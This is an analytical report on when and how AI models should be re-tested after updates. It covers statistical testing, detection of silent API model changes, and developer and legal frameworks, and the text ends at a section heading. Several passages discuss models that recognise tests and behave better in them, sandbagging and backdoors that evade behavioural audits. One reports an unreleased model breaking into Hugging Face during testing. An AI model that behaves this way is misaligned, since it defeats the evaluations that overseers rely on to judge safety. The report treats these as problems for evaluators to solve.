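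The equivalent for an AI system is to compare every version with a fixed baseline, usually the version that went through the original assessment. The total permitted loss is then *d*, however many updates there are. But the developer has to keep the baseline working so it can answer new test questions, which is difficult if it depends on a rented model that the supplier later retires. A fixed baseline also protects only the original level of quality. If the product improves from 90% to 96%, a later version that scores 90% will still pass, although the score has dropped six points.

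The FDA's advice to compare each new version with both the original and the latest one would prevent a sudden drop from 96% to 90%, but the product could still slip back to 90% in small steps. To prevent that, the developer has to compare each new version with every version it has approved. More good updates will fail this stricter test.

### Bad updates that pass by luck

A fixed baseline doesn't protect against chance. If each unacceptable update has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 independent ones passes is

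1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The developer doesn't have to be dishonest for this to happen. It only has to keep submitting updates that are worse than it thinks.

The usual remedy is an error budget. The tester caps the chance of approving even one bad update over the whole series, say at 5%, and divides that 5% among the tests. With 20 updates, each test gets 0.25%, and needs about 2.2 times as many questions as a test at 5% to have the same chance of approving a good update. A series with no planned end is a bigger difficulty, because the tester has to keep giving new tests smaller shares, until almost nothing can pass. Statisticians call this "alpha-death", after the Greek letter they use for the error rate.

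Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated different policies for approving updates to an imaginary device that sorted patients into those with and without a disease. An update was acceptable if it lost no more than five points of sensitivity or specificity and improved at least one of them.

In one scenario, each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Each update could look like a reasonable trade-off, but two in a row left the device worse on both measures. In another scenario, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

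| Approval policy | Sensitivity after gradual decline | Sensitivity after rises and falls |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve every update | No better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, under an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| The same, with extra budget for proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

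Comparing only with the latest version led to bio-creep in the first scenario. That policy approved about nine updates, and performance fell by roughly seven points on both measures. Comparing with the first version worked well there, but badly in the scenario where quality rose and fell. The first version was weak in that second scenario, so many later versions passed even when they were worse than the one they replaced. The policies with an error budget did well in both scenarios.

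Those policies avoid alpha-death by applying the budget to a moving window. The simulations capped the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each test used part of this allowance, which became available again once the test left the window. The guarantee therefore covers a recent period, not the whole life of the product. The last policy in the table also let the developer earn budget by showing that a version was clearly better than an earlier benchmark.

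When most updates are good, a cautious policy can lower average performance by delaying them. In a scenario where every proposed update was four points better than the version in use, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the whole period under the basic error budget. It averaged 77.1% under a policy that compared updates only with the latest version, because good updates reached patients sooner.

A more serious weakness is that the error budget's guarantee holds only if the patients stay much the same, so that the data come from the same distribution throughout. Feng and colleagues point this out in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020). When they simulated patients who changed so much that the better of two versions kept switching, average sensitivity was 68.7% with the error budget and 71.2% with no updates at all. They suggest that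 human experts review a device thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between. That seems even more sensible for a general assistant, whose users may start asking for quite different things within months.

### Using the same test again

The tests described so far all use fresh data. But good test data are expensive, so developers are tempted to reuse the same set. With each result, they learn something about those particular cases. If they keep the changes that pass and drop the ones that fail, the product gradually adapts to chance features of the test set.

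Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who did this on purpose. The starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases and learned only whether each had passed. With an error rate of 10% per test and no correction for reuse, at least one worse update passed in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025. (AUC is the chance that the model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it.)

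One remedy is to release less information about the test, for example by adding random noise to the scores or rounding them coarsely. These methods can offer mathematical guarantees, but they often need very large test sets. At the extreme, the tester tells the developer only "pass" or "fail". The simulation shows that even this reveals too much unless the tester also corrects the error rate.

The simplest correction is to divide the error budget equally among all the tests that could ever happen. The developer's next proposal can depend on every earlier result, so 15 rounds of pass-or-fail answers lead to 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible tests. Each test gets such a tiny share of the budget that good updates rarely pass. A better method is alpha-recycling, in which the tester reuses a passing update's share of the budget for later tests. The tester can save more of the budget by taking into account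 that successive versions are usually similar.

The researchers tried these corrections with a developer who mostly proposed good updates, using 800 test cases for 15 rounds. Equal division approved an average of two updates, recycling 4.5, and their best method 5.5. This last method requires the developer to describe in advance how it would update the model if it ignored the test results. A company with a predetermined change control plan would already have done some of that work.

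A fixed test set is still useful because it shows directly how two versions differ. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set of important cases and past failures, which the company reruns whenever it changes the model, the prompts or the documents the system uses. If the system learns in use, the company must also keep the test prompts out of the system's training data and memory. It makes sense to add secret, fresh questions to check that the product hasn't just adapted to the frozen ones.

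### How many prompts, and how many false alarms?

These problems become much larger when updates are frequent. Suppose a model correctly refuses 99% of harmful requests, and the developer wants to know if a new version refuses only 98%. That one-point drop would double the number of harmful requests the model complies with.

The number of prompts needed depends on two kinds of error. Here the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, meaning that the test flags a version that is no worse. It also wants an 80% chance, called the power of the test, of detecting a real fall to 98%. These choices give the factors 1.645 and 0.842 in the standard formula:

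*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.02) / 0.01² ≈ 1,800 prompts for each version.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of calculation, known as power analysis, to find out whether a test can detect the drop in question. The number of prompts needed grows quickly as the drop gets smaller. To detect a drop from 99% to 98.9%, the developer would need about 128,000 prompts per version.

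At Cursor's pace of one version every five hours, a developer would release about 1,750 versions a year. Testing each one would take about 3.2 million prompts. Even if the model never got worse, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms a year, or one every four days, and engineers would probably start to ignore them. A real one-point fall would still have a 20% chance of going undetected in its first test.

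An error budget can fix the false alarms, but it requires more prompts. To keep the chance of even one false alarm in a year at 5%, with the same statistical power, the developer would need roughly 7,000 prompts per version, or about 12 million a year. That is feasible if an AI model grades the answers, but not if human experts have to. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, puts the cost of a strong AI grader at about $0.0016 per answer, so the grading would cost around $19,000, plus the cost of generating the answers.

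### Tests that allow constant checking

Judging each version only on its own test results wastes information. If a version starts refusing less and the next one inherits the fault, the results from both are evidence of the same problem. A developer would therefore like to keep pooling results across versions and raise an alarm as soon as they look bad.

Ordinary statistical tests don't allow for repeated checks. Their 5% error rate assumes that the tester fixes the sample size in advance and looks at the results once. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, explained that website experiments become unreliable if people watch the results continuously and stop when they like what they see. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who checks constantly is certain to find a "significant" result eventually,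 even if nothing is wrong. When Li repeated a standard 5% test after every new observation, it raised a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

Sequential tests solve this problem, and one way to build them is to imagine a gambler betting against the model. The gambler starts with $1 and bets that the refusal rate has fallen from 99% to 98%. Each correct refusal multiplies the money by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1%. Each failure to refuse multiplies it by 0.02/0.01, which doubles it. If the true refusal rate is still 99%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

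0.99 × (0.98/0.99) + 0.01 × 2 = 1.

A gambler who makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. So the developer can check the gambler's money after every prompt and raise the alarm when it reaches $20, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. After 1,000 prompts, the gambler has about 4 cents if there were 10 failures, or about $50 if there were 20, in which case the alarm has gone off.

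If the refusal rate has fallen to 98%, this test takes a little over 800 prompts on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 1,800 above, because it assumes the original 99% is known. The test can also run across versions. As long as every version refuses at least 99% of the time, the 5% limit applies to the entire series, so the developer avoids the 88 false alarms.

The gambler loses almost all their money over a long healthy period, so the test is then slow to detect a decline. After 10,000 prompts at the original 99%, it would typically need nearly 9,000 more to detect a fall to 98%. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem with versions of their test that look for a change partway through the data.

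*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) used the betting method to compare a changed model with a fixed baseline. The researchers gave both models the same prompts and used software to score how toxic the answers were. A small neural network placed the bets, learning from earlier scores what kind of difference to expect. The researchers then removed the safety training from three open models in stages. For one, Llama-3-8B, the test detected even the least altered copies almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. False alarms stayed below 5%.

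Their test also has a tolerance, which works like a non-inferiority margin but with the burden of proof reversed. In a non-inferiority test, the developer must prove that the loss is small, whereas under this test the model stays in service until there is proof that the change is large. A regulator that wants to protect the public should prefer a non-inferiority test for approving an update, and can use this test to monitor the product afterward.

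### When the grader changes

All of this assumes the scores mean the same thing throughout. If an AI model grades the answers, the grader's developer may update it too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) studied five version changes in models that grade essays. All five made the grader measurably harsher or more lenient, and none passed a test of whether the old and new versions agreed equally well with the reference scores. The direction of the change varied even within a single company's models, so a tester couldn't apply a standard correction.

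Li proposes keeping a fixed set of answers that people have already scored, and regularly asking the current grader to score some of them again. Changes in the product can't affect these old answers, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores changes, the grader must have changed. In Li's experiments, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs where one model silently replaced another, and in 110 of 120 runs where someone had made the grading instructions stricter.

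The experiments also showed why testers should divide the results by topic. When quality fell slightly in only one topic, a test on the combined scores never detected the drop, but separate tests for each topic did.

### Changes that nobody announces

A regulator or customer often has no copy of the model and can only send it prompts over the internet. Without an announcement, they may not know there is a new version to test. Since late 2025, researchers have found cheap ways to check whether a model has changed.

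A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and some providers reveal the highest ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to detect changes in models. They sent the prompt "x" every hour and compared the average probabilities over time. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It costs about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1 prices.

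The researchers watched 189 hosted models for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, where customers might expect the host to run the published weights unchanged. They found none in the 19 models hosted by OpenAI. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly.

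Only 23% of the services they checked reveal these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a related team used only the text of the answers. They looked for prompts where two possible first words were almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the weights can then make the model choose the same one every time. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 hosted models changed. One of these changes matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

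Other methods test whether a host is secretly using a cheaper model. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, detected all 155 substitutions it was tested on and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. A host could make detection harder by swapping the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) examined hosts that did this for one request in ten. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, it caught them at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

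Providers could use such checks too, because they don't always notice changes in their own products. Chauvin and colleagues recount that bugs in Anthropic's systems in 2025 made Claude's answers worse for weeks before the company found them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

These methods show that something changed, but not whether the product got worse. Different chips or software can also trigger them. A product that updates every five hours would trigger them constantly, so they are most useful for checking a promise that a version is frozen. They also miss learning specific to one customer, because someone checking from another account reaches a different copy or memory. And a provider that recognized the monitoring prompts could send them to the old version.

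### What a larger sample can't reveal

Random testing is a poor way to find rare disasters. If a version handles *n* random prompts without failing, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A clean result on 1,800 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of one in 600. To rule out a rate of one in a million, the tester would need about three million prompts without a failure, and would have to start again after any update that might affect the result.

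Testers can search for failures instead of choosing prompts at random. This finds faults much faster, and one clear example may be enough to stop a release. But a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because its value depends on how good the search was. The guarantee from Zhou and colleagues covers only failures that affect a group of prompts above a chosen size. Richter and colleagues likewise say that their test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only when given a particular trigger.

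A dangerous ability is even harder to test for, because a failure rate doesn't measure it well. If a model can design a working bioweapon for one skilled user, it hardly matters that it gives useless answers to 10,000 others. A tester who doesn't know how to get the model to perform at its best may never see the ability, and more prompts of the same kind won't help.

More prompts also don't help if the model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them, because they only measure its test behavior more precisely. A non-inferiority test is especially vulnerable to this. According to *Through the looking glass*, a drug trial that can't distinguish a good treatment from a bad one may wrongly show that the new drug is no worse. Similarly, if every version of a model behaves perfectly whenever it detects a test, every update will pass.

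Some drug trials guard against this by including a placebo, which ought to do worse. AI testers can likewise include a copy of the model deliberately made less safe, as Richter and colleagues did. If the test doesn't catch that copy, it is too weak. Catching it shows only that the test can detect that particular fault, and the test might still miss a model that hides its behavior. Richter and colleagues describe measuring deception and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) as an open problem.

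Scoring real conversations avoids prompts that look like tests. It works well for common faults such as flattery, but very few users ask for help with a bioweapon, so even a large sample of everyday use would provide almost no evidence of how the model responds to such requests.

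## When must a frontier model be tested again after release?

The duty to re-test frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their day, comes partly from the safety frameworks in which developers set their capability thresholds. The EU, California and New York have since adopted laws that rely heavily on those frameworks.

All of these rules require an assessment when a new model is clearly more capable, and some also set a timetable. None has a provision specifically for models that learn from use, so whether such a model ever needs a second test depends on how broadly one reads rules written for ordinary releases.

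### Anthropic's regular risk reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and was still current on December 2, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page. The policy is voluntary, and its main instrument is the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers every model Anthropic offers to the public on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. It also covers models used only inside the company if they pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

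A Risk Report, unlike a system card, isn't tied to a release, so the same model can appear in several reports while it is on sale. But the policy doesn't require new tests for each report. Anthropic promises to document its evaluations of each model, their results and the safeguards in place, and it may analyse similar models together. It can reasonably reuse old results for a frozen model, but not for one that has been learning for five months.

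Anthropic must publish a separate analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. The second is when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those models, in which case it has 30 days to publish. A model that becomes more capable while customers use it fits neither case well, because Anthropic has already released it and it isn't internal.

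The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report and decide what to do about the models it covers. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose directors. If the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models create the risk anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

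Earlier versions of the policy had firmer triggers. From October 2024, Anthropic promised a comprehensive assessment when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements from further training. (Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains in the efficiency of the methods.) Anthropic (2026) says it extended the time limit from three months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing, and acknowledges that it once finished its evaluations three days late. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version also committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of ability.

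The current policy has neither the fourfold rule nor the six-month rule. The six-month rule would have worked fairly well for a model that learns from use, because it counted small improvements even when the model kept its name. The fourfold rule would probably have missed most of this learning, which may need little computing power compared with the original training.

### A threshold that no single release crossed

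Anthropic meets its threshold for AI-accelerated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The announcement in November 2026 was based on the second condition.

For the second route, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improving at double the normal rate. It defines "normal" in two ways, as the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and as the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

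Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it grows in one year by

9² = 81,

and not by 18. Doubling how much work each researcher gets done would not necessarily achieve this.

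The word "expect" lets the company act before the results arrive. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place. Zinner also points out that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the announcement, stated with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. The two documents are consistent because the card is about one model and the announcement is about the company's expected progress.

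The evidence had been close to the threshold for months. METR, an independent evaluator with access to the unredacted August risk report, calculated from the report's figures that the acceleration was 1.97 times, just below the required 2. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. Outsiders have less information about the November decision. Zinner notes that Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

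A developer can write a trigger that applies before its next product release. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats. It also plans systematic assessments of Claude's behavior, ambitious security research, and outside review of its Risk Reports. Under the full review procedure, reviewers see almost everything and have 30 days to comment publicly.

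But this trigger measures the pace of Anthropic's own research, which the company can follow internally. It would not show what a customer's copy had learned in a laboratory. In July, Anthropic also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and clarified that it would not consider the threshold met if help from AI only offset a slowdown with other causes.

### OpenAI's broader wording

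OpenAI is replacing its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite in August, after an unreleased model broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face during testing. As of December 5, there is no public sign of the new version. OpenAI still applied the existing framework's thresholds in *Path to Astra*, from September.

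The framework applies to any "new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks. That report describes how OpenAI protects against severe harm from a model and how well the protections work. Examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability, and significant changes in the conditions of use, such as letting customers fine-tune a model or publishing its weights.

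Letting a model learn from use would probably count as a significant change in conditions. The list of such changes includes fine-tuning by customers, and a model that updates its weights from customers' work is changing in a very similar way, with no planned end. If so, OpenAI would have to assess what the model might learn before it learned anything, which is an advantage over a rule that covers only finished models.

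The provision on small updates is less useful once learning has begun, because an update needs an assessment if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability, and the company can discover that gain only by measuring the model. According to a footnote, versions fine-tuned from a model below the High threshold, the lower of the framework's two levels, will usually need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that ability has risen significantly.

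Better prompting or tools can also make an unchanged model more dangerous. OpenAI tries to allow for this by testing models at their highest settings with the best tools available, and it treats the results as a lower bound on what people may eventually get from those models. It promises to keep track of new techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed, but not to rerun them on every released model when somebody finds a better technique.

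For these tests, OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses. Cao and colleagues measured a loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning, but such a loss would not change the model's scores on these tests. If the model is below the High threshold, the framework requires no special safeguards against misuse, so weaker refusals alone would not call for a new assessment. If it is above the threshold, refusals may be among the protections in the Safeguards Report, and OpenAI promises to review those protections when it has reasonable evidence that they aren't working.

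Protections outside the model may be more likely to keep working after the model changes. Anthropic's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons include classifiers, which are separate programs that look for dangerous requests and answers. These don't have to change when the model does, although they might miss dangerous answers if the model learned to phrase them in an unusual way.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. It also recommends whether to release a model and with what safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees that decision.

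OpenAI's judgement of its Astra model changed as it gathered more evidence. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August, reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the framework's higher level. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet it. OpenAI made both judgements before release, when it could still hold the model back.

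Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. A check on continued training would suit a product like Cursor's better than a check at release. But OpenAI is still working on the framework that would contain the requirement, and its guidelines address frontier training runs and do not mention ordinary use by customers.

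### Google DeepMind and the three frameworks compared

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, calls for a risk assessment when the company first releases a frontier model to the public. A later version of the model needs another assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. This duty lasts until Google retires the model or releases a more capable one. The tests have alert thresholds below the dangerous level to give the company time to respond. Google DeepMind originally aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, but the third version has no fixed intervals.

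| Possible trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Yes, if significantly more capable than those already analysed | Yes, every frontier model released to the public | Yes, at first public release |
| Update to a released model | Not a separate trigger | Yes, if it could plausibly reach a threshold not yet addressed | Yes, if it adds meaningful abilities or performs materially better |
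| More computing power | No fixed amount | No fixed amount | No fixed amount |
| Elapsed time | A Risk Report every three to six months | Not in the *Preparedness Framework* | No fixed interval |
| Wider access or new features | Not a separate trigger | Yes, if the old reports no longer apply | Some large-scale internal uses |
| Learning from use | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

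All three companies have moved away from using fixed amounts of computing power to decide when to re-test a model, and towards their own judgement of whether it is meaningfully more capable. This is reasonable because better training methods can improve a model without much more computing power. However, an outsider can use a fixed number to tell when a test is due. Under the current rules, an outsider would usually need the test results to know that the company should have run the tests.

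These frameworks also cover only very severe harm, which OpenAI's framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of the frameworks would have required a new assessment of the GPT-4o update just because it flattered users.

### The EU code follows the whole life of a model

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

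The code requires a full risk assessment before a model reaches the market and continued assessment afterwards. Developers must run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points they choose in advance. The trigger points could depend on time, computing power, the number of users or new tools. Developers must also monitor the model in use and take account of serious incidents. If any of this raises concern, they must investigate more broadly or repeat the full assessment.

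The developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools, different uses, a serious incident, and better testing methods that cast doubt on the old results. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. Otherwise, it must finish within a reasonable time after learning of the problem.

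For its most capable models, a developer must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) and "affordances" (what its tools and access allow it to do) have not changed. It can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with another model.

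That last exception lets a developer skip some of the usual outside evaluation for a model that resembles one whose risks are already well understood. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant quick tests, apart from a negligible margin of error, and must have no known difference that would foreseeably raise the risk. The developer must also know enough about the earlier model to judge. The exception suits a slightly cheaper version of an existing model. It is a poor fit for one that keeps learning, because the comparison applies only to the model as it was when compared.

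In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how it meets its legal duties. The framework follows the EU code closely but has a narrower test for when reports need updating. Every six months, OpenAI will decide whether its most capable models need an updated report, and it considers an update unnecessary if their capabilities have not materially changed. The code's exception also requires unchanged propensities. A model that had learned to refuse fewer harmful requests, but had no new capabilities, would not qualify for the code's exception but might still qualify for OpenAI's. OpenAI would still have to update the report if it had reasonable grounds to think its earlier justification no longer held.

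The EU approach mostly avoids deciding whether a changed model is a new one. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a developer's further work on a model as part of the same model's life. The approach focuses on whether the report is still accurate, which is a better question for a model that changes every day. But a developer may not have "reasonable grounds" to suspect a change unless it looks for one. In its document, OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe the risks have changed. For a model that keeps learning, the most useful trigger would require a test even without such a reason.

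Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, either to check compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. It can order a provider to reduce a risk, and it can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. It can also fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law doesn't require the Commission to test any model on a schedule.

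### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

California's SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. They must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year.

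The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers set their own test for when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report, and they must explain that test in their frameworks. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its framework under California's SB 53, but it does not contain the phrase "substantially modified". The closest provision is the rule on updating Model Reports, which OpenAI limits to models subject to the EU's AI Act. The section on lighter evaluations applies more widely, but lists only possible triggers. The framework does not make clear whether a particular update needs a new transparency report under SB 53. Anthropic covers its SB 53 duties in a document separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

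New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. After its original passage, legislators rewrote it to follow California's law closely, including the duty to report on new and substantially modified models. But New York sets a 72-hour deadline for telling the state about a serious safety incident, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

Both laws identify frontier models partly by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. California also counts the computing power the developer uses for later fine-tuning and other material changes. Wilf-Townsend argues that such thresholds will become less reliable if models gain abilities from their users, because the computing power used in the original training will be a worse guide to what a particular copy can do. A copy below the threshold might learn more in a year of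 specialised work than would be expected from its training total. Rules aimed at companies' general safety practices have a similar problem, since they mostly govern what a developer does before users start teaching the model.

Developers and critics have already disagreed about which releases need a system card or model card. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that it didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. The month before, Google had publicly released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, calling the release experimental. It published the card some weeks later. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking an international safety commitment. Both disputes came before SB 53 took effect and concerned voluntary promises. They involved named models with launch dates, which are much easier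 to argue about than gradual changes to a model that keeps its name.

A bill in the US Congress would go further than the state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The effect on ordinary updates depends on how the final text defines a release. If each new version needs approval, a company that updates its model every five hours would need approval several times a day. If only the first release needs it, the model could change substantially without further approval. As a middle option, the regulator could approve a described range of changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices.

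### A model that crosses a threshold in use

To see how these rules work together, suppose that a developer releases an assistant in January 2027. Each customer has a separate copy, whose weights change as it learns from that customer's work. Before release, tests show that the model can't give a beginner meaningful help with making a known biological weapon. A pharmaceutical company then uses its copy every day to plan and troubleshoot experiments. By April, that copy can give a beginner such help, though nobody has asked it to and nothing has gone wrong. This example adapts Wilf-Townsend's hypothetical case by adding dates.

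| Rule | Would it catch the change? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Only if the company tests the changed copy for its next Risk Report | Up to about seven months after the change |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | It could identify the danger when the company switches learning on; later, only if someone notices the gain | January, or no fixed date |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Only if the company treats the copy as a later version with meaningful new abilities | No fixed date |
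| EU code of practice | Yes, if a scheduled test includes the copy or other evidence reveals the gain | At the developer's chosen trigger points, or with the six-monthly report in July |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Doubtful, because the developer has not clearly deployed a modified version | Possibly only after a serious incident |
| The Commission's own powers | Yes, if it has reason to investigate and tests the right copy | No fixed date |

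The seven months under Anthropic's policy are the sum of two delays. If the copy crosses the threshold just after the date covered by one report, that report may take up to 30 days to appear, and the next may take up to six months more. Even then, Anthropic would find the change only if it tested customers' copies, and it is unclear from the policy whether each copy counts as a publicly deployed model.

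OpenAI's framework could apply earliest. If the company treated learning from use as it treats fine-tuning by customers, it would have to consider the danger in January. It could fine-tune a copy of the model on a large amount of biology data and test what that copy could do. If the result crossed the threshold, OpenAI would need stronger safeguards before anyone used the product. But such a test is a forecast, and the model might learn things from real laboratory work that were not in the fine-tuning data.

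The EU code has the best chance of catching the change after release, because it combines continuing checks with a regular report. But it lets the developer choose what to test. A developer that tests only the original January model will find no change and may wrongly conclude that it can skip the July update.

Testing a sample of copies would help, but not very much if few of them have become dangerous. Suppose there are 10,000 copies and ten have crossed the threshold. A random sample of 100 would include at least one of those ten with a probability of about

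1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%.

The developer could do better by concentrating on customers who work in biology. But it would need to know how customers use their copies, and Wilf-Townsend warns that continuously monitoring individual copies could raise serious privacy concerns. For example, a drug company might not want the developer to examine a copy that had learned from its unpublished research.

If the customer runs the model on its own computers, the developer may be unable to inspect it. The company frameworks then cover little beyond the original decision to release the weights. The customer may be the only party able to test its copy, but the AI Act would give it a provider's duties only in some cases.

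The case is easier if all users share one set of weights. The developer then has the changed model and can test one version for everybody. Each update to the weights is also a new release, so SB 53's duty to report on a substantially modified version could apply. But the law doesn't specify which earlier version to compare with. If each version is compared only with the one before it, many small gains could add up over a year without any version needing a report. A developer could prevent this by committing, in the framework California already requires, to compare every version with the last one it fully assessed.

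A change in behaviour would be harder to catch than a gain in ability. Suppose the model already had the dangerous knowledge in January but reliably refused to share it, and by April the pharmaceutical company's copy had stopped refusing. The tests OpenAI runs on a version without refusals would give the same result in both months. But because the model was above the threshold from the start, the developer would need safeguards that don't depend entirely on refusals, and would have to review those safeguards if there was evidence they had failed. Under the EU code, the change in the model's propensities would itself be a reason to update the report.

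The code already lets a developer make these duties concrete, because the Model Report has to name conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For a learning assistant, the developer could name a maximum score on an automated biology test and promise to run the test on every copy once a month, inside the customer's own system if necessary. The developer would receive only the score, not the customer's research. A copy that exceeded the maximum would stop learning until somebody had examined it. In this example, the developer would find out in May at the latest.

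## Should re-testing follow the calendar, measured drift or something else?

The monthly biology test in that example follows the calendar. A re-evaluation trigger is anything that obliges someone to test a system again, so it could also be a set amount of further training, a measured change in the system, a new tool or group of users, or an incident. None of these works well alone, because each misses changes that another would catch.

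### Fixed dates

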